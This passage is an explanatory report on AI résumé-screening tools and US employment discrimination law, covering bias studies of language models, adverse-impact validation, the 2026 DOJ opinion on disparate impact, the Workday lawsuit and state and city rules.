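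These ratios are impressive for real applicants, and much better than those in the laboratory-style experiments. But they come from the platform's own data, and individual jobs could have ratios below 0.8 even when the average is higher. The ratios also measure only who passed, so to rule out the lottery explanation, an employer would need evidence that the same models, at the same cutoffs, picked people who later did well.

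### Résumé screening with language models

Most of this research predates the use of large language models to read résumés. Researchers often test these models by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the scores. In a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, several models scored résumés with women's names higher and those with Black men's names lower when qualifications were comparable. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, summarize that experiment and several others that found racial or gender gaps, but their own test had different results.

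Researchers gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 job roles and varied the names separately from the qualifications. They tested names associated with different races and ethnic groups, as well as Indian surnames associated with particular castes, and found little or no bias in any of the models. But when they asked the models to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did.

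The two results needn't conflict, since the studies used different models, résumés and instructions. An employer can't assume that either result applies to its own system. Name tests are also narrower than an adverse impact analysis. Because they hold qualifications constant, they can show that names don't affect a model's decisions, but not how many real applicants from each group will pass. A model could treat every name alike and still reject more women because it penalizes gaps in employment.

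Oswald is a co-principal investigator of a study of AI in hiring, McCaig reports in *New NSF grant to fund study of how AI affects hiring process*. The National Science Foundation funds the study, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, leads it. The team is developing a system called Trapeze to help human resources staff check and influence the programs that match and rank candidates, according to *Collaborative Research*, a project listing from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The project runs from September 2023 to August 2027. The listing includes plans for open-source software and training materials but no findings yet.

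### May an employer adjust scores by group?

The simplest way to remove adverse impact would be to give each group its own cutoff or scoring formula, but SIOP warns in its 2023 recommendations that scoring groups differently may be illegal. Hickman and colleagues say that using race as a predictor, or building a separate model for each group, is likely illegal in the United States. Both practices would treat applicants differently because of race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting test scores by group.

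Changing a test during its design is legally safer. Hickman and colleagues expect their method to be legal because it alters only the training data, and the same model scores every later applicant. They rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because pass rates differed by race. They read the decision as letting employers adjust a test for fairness while designing it, but not during or after its use.

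The algorithms that Zhang and colleagues studied are harder to classify legally. They use race only in training, but then give higher scores to applicants who resemble members of a minority group. A court could see this as careful test design or as an indirect racial preference.

In *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, Scherer, King and Mrkonich want courts and agencies to settle such doubts by accepting certain fairness techniques. Employers that leave a gap in place risk disparate impact claims, and the three argue that trying to reduce it should not expose employers to claims of intentional discrimination. Their proposal would not excuse weak tests, since it would still require a job analysis and a model based on the job's important functions.

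They argue for what the law should allow, so an employer that relied on their argument today would be taking a risk. The employer would be safer looking for other job-related measures that predict equally well and have smaller group differences. A plaintiff would try to find the same kind of measure in the last stage of a disparate impact case.

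## What is left of the argument if the federal guidelines are withdrawn?

Until 2025 the federal government broadly agreed with Oswald and his colleagues that old rules for tests apply to new technology. OFCCP told contractors so in 2019. Tippins testified at an EEOC hearing on AI in January 2023, and that May the agency published advice applying the Uniform Guidelines to hiring software. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC at the time, still defends this approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that a program that scores résumés should be judged like any other screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires.

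### How the government changed its position

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind much of OFCCP's work, and the EEOC took its advice on hiring software off its website. In April he ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants could still sue.

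In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's new chair, asked the Justice Department whether her agency's reading of the disparate impact rules was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on June 9 that it was not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Lucas said the opinion would "provide clarity", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026).

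DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, reports that the EEOC voted on June 29 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action without asking for public comment. In July OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

The EEOC is addressing the Uniform Guidelines through two rules. One would rescind the parts that tell employers how to justify a procedure with adverse impact. The agency planned to finish this rule in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The other, on recordkeeping, was at an earlier stage in July, according to the law firm Seyfarth. By October the EEOC had sent the White House its proposal to withdraw the Guidelines, Law360 reported. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December, so the Guidelines were still formally in force.

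The recordkeeping rule may matter as much as the other one, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing the race and sex of the applicants. These records look safe for now. On June 24, two weeks after the legal opinion, White House reviewers extended their approval of data collection under the Guidelines to June 2029, DirectEmployers reports. The EEOC wants to stop collecting the yearly workforce reports required of tens of thousands of private employers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), but those reports count employees rather than applicants, so they help little in checking a hiring tool.

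### The Justice Department's case

The Office of Legal Counsel's argument is mainly about incentives. An employer that fears a disparate impact claim can prove its test is job-related or change who passes. If the proof is expensive, the employer may hire by race instead. The lawyers' main example is the firefighters' exam in *Ricci*. The city could keep the results and risk a disparate impact suit, or discard them and deny promotions to people who had earned them. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and the lawyers argue that it also bars the government from pressing employers to do so.

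They stop short of saying that all disparate impact claims are unconstitutional. Instead they read Title VII narrowly, so that a gap between groups serves only as a clue that an employer may have meant to discriminate. This moves most of the work from the employer to the plaintiff:

| Question | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test job-related? | If it has adverse impact, the employer must validate it | Courts should presume so, and the employer needs only a rational business reason |
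| What caused the gap? | The employer looks for the part of its hiring process responsible | The plaintiff must prove that a specific practice caused it |
| Is there a better alternative? | The employer looks for one as part of its validation study | The plaintiff must prove that one exists, has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account |

The presumption covers aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diploma requirements. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against two such requirements because neither was significantly related to job performance. The lawyers reply that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the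 lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

The lawyers also object to the paperwork. They count 34 essential items in the Guidelines for documenting a criterion-related study and 19 for content validation. They cite the averages and spread of test scores, and any corrections for unreliable measures, as examples of excessive detail. A psychologist would normally report these anyway, since a correlation is hard to interpret without them. A small firm with no psychologist could reasonably find the list baffling.

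### Who should have to supply the evidence?

Oswald and his co-authors want the companies that develop and use a tool to show that it works. Under the Justice Department's reading, an employer with little such evidence would usually win, because the plaintiff would have to prove most of the case.

SIOP would not accept the sales model that relies on theology courses just because it correlates with sales. Under the opinion, an employer could probably defend the model with that correlation, since it is rational to look for people who resemble good salespeople. The lawyers do not discuss AI, and a court might still find the predictor arbitrary. But the employer would have much less reason to find out why the predictor works.

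The demand for an equally effective alternative is also a problem, because a plaintiff can't show that another tool works as well as the employer's without knowing how well the employer's works. If the employer never validated its tool, there may be no figure to compare. The lawyers would also let the employer win whenever the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

Few of the methods researchers have tried for reducing adverse impact would meet this standard. Hickman and colleagues balanced the training data, which made their best model somewhat less accurate, and an employer could cite that loss as a reason to refuse the method. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with the method in Campion's 2024 study, which improved prediction and reduced adverse impact, if it cost no more than the employer's own.

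The Justice Department has a point about large employers, because an agency that relied on statistical significance alone could demand a validation study from almost any of them. But its lawyers go too far when they say that virtually every practice has some adverse impact, since the four-fifths rule excuses many small gaps. The opinion also contains no figures on how often employers have hired by race to avoid a validation study. Validation can protect an employer from pressure to hire by race, because a good study gives it a reason to keep a test whose pass rates differ between groups.

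The charge of race-conscious decision-making fits some AI tools better than it fits validation. Zhang and colleagues' algorithms, for example, give a bonus to applicants who are likely to belong to a minority group. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Under this view, balancing the training data could also be illegal, although Hickman and colleagues expected courts to allow it. Employers can also no longer defend new affirmative action plans by saying that they relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 guidelines.

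If an employer trying to follow the opinion refuses an equally good test with less adverse impact, a court may treat the refusal as a sign of discrimination. But if it adopts the test to reduce that impact, a rejected White applicant could call that discrimination too. The safest reason for switching is that the new test predicts performance better, and the employer would need a validation study to show that.

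### What doesn't depend on the Guidelines

If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, Oswald's argument loses its clearest federal rule, the duty to validate a test that has adverse impact, and the government's detailed description of an acceptable validation study. But Zheliabovskii points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) that the DOJ opinion does not change Title VII or stop private plaintiffs from bringing disparate impact claims. State-law claims also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

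Judges will therefore have to decide how much evidence an employer needs. They don't have to follow the opinion, and they may still consult the Guidelines because many earlier decisions relied on them. But since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they could reject both the 1978 approach and the 2026 one.

The EEOC says that its rule would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines, but of the other agencies behind the 1978 document, only the Labor Department is left. The Justice Department now calls the Guidelines unconstitutional, and OPM, which took over from the Civil Service Commission, has dropped them.

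OPM rejected the Guidelines as unlawful but kept the requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. These are close to what SIOP asks of AI-based assessments. An administration hostile to disparate impact claims evidently sees no conflict between its view of the law and careful test design. The requirements cover only the government's own hiring, so they don't bind a private company that buys a video interview tool.

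SIOP's Principles and the broader Standards also call for evidence of validity whether or not a test has adverse impact. Employers have their own reason to want this evidence, since a tool that picks the wrong people wastes money, and they can require validation results before buying a product. But the law has probably been a large part of their motive. Even the psychologists whom Wu and colleagues consulted valued job analysis largely as a legal defense, and some employers may stop paying for it if they no longer expect to need that defense.

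Neither Oswald nor SIOP seems to have responded publicly to the opinion or to the planned withdrawal of the Guidelines.

### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, could show how much private plaintiffs can achieve without government help. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, and the plaintiffs now allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that use its software. If that theory succeeds, both vendors and employers will have a legal reason to gather evidence about their tools.

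In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A June 2026 ruling let the claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Workday is now trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings of November 10, in which the company says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim. The lawsuit concerns three features, one of which compares a résumé with a job posting. Workday says that two different companies built them with different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. *AI Hiring Bias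 Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge will hear the request to break up the age claim on March 9, 2027.

The court has not yet decided whether the features are job-related or have adverse impact. But if each customer sets up the software differently, as Workday argues, a vendor's general validation study is less useful, because a good result at one company is weak evidence for another.

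The June opinion may have little effect on the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address age discrimination. Employers also face a lower standard under age discrimination law, where they can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. So even if the plaintiffs win the right to sue together, the case could end without a validation study.

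### State and city laws

Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares groups' selection rates or scores but doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that scored applicants at random could pass. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, Mills reports, but an audit by the state comptroller in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement.

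Under a Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026, employers can't use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim. An employer that rejected someone because of a program's score is still responsible for the decision.

California's rules, which took effect in October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and how well, so they come closer to rewarding the work that Oswald wants companies to do. Illinois has prohibited AI hiring practices with a discriminatory effect since January 2026, and New Jersey has its own disparate impact rules, for which DCI Consulting (2026) has published a guide. A company that hires in these states will still need to check its tools for adverse impact after the EEOC withdraws its Guidelines.
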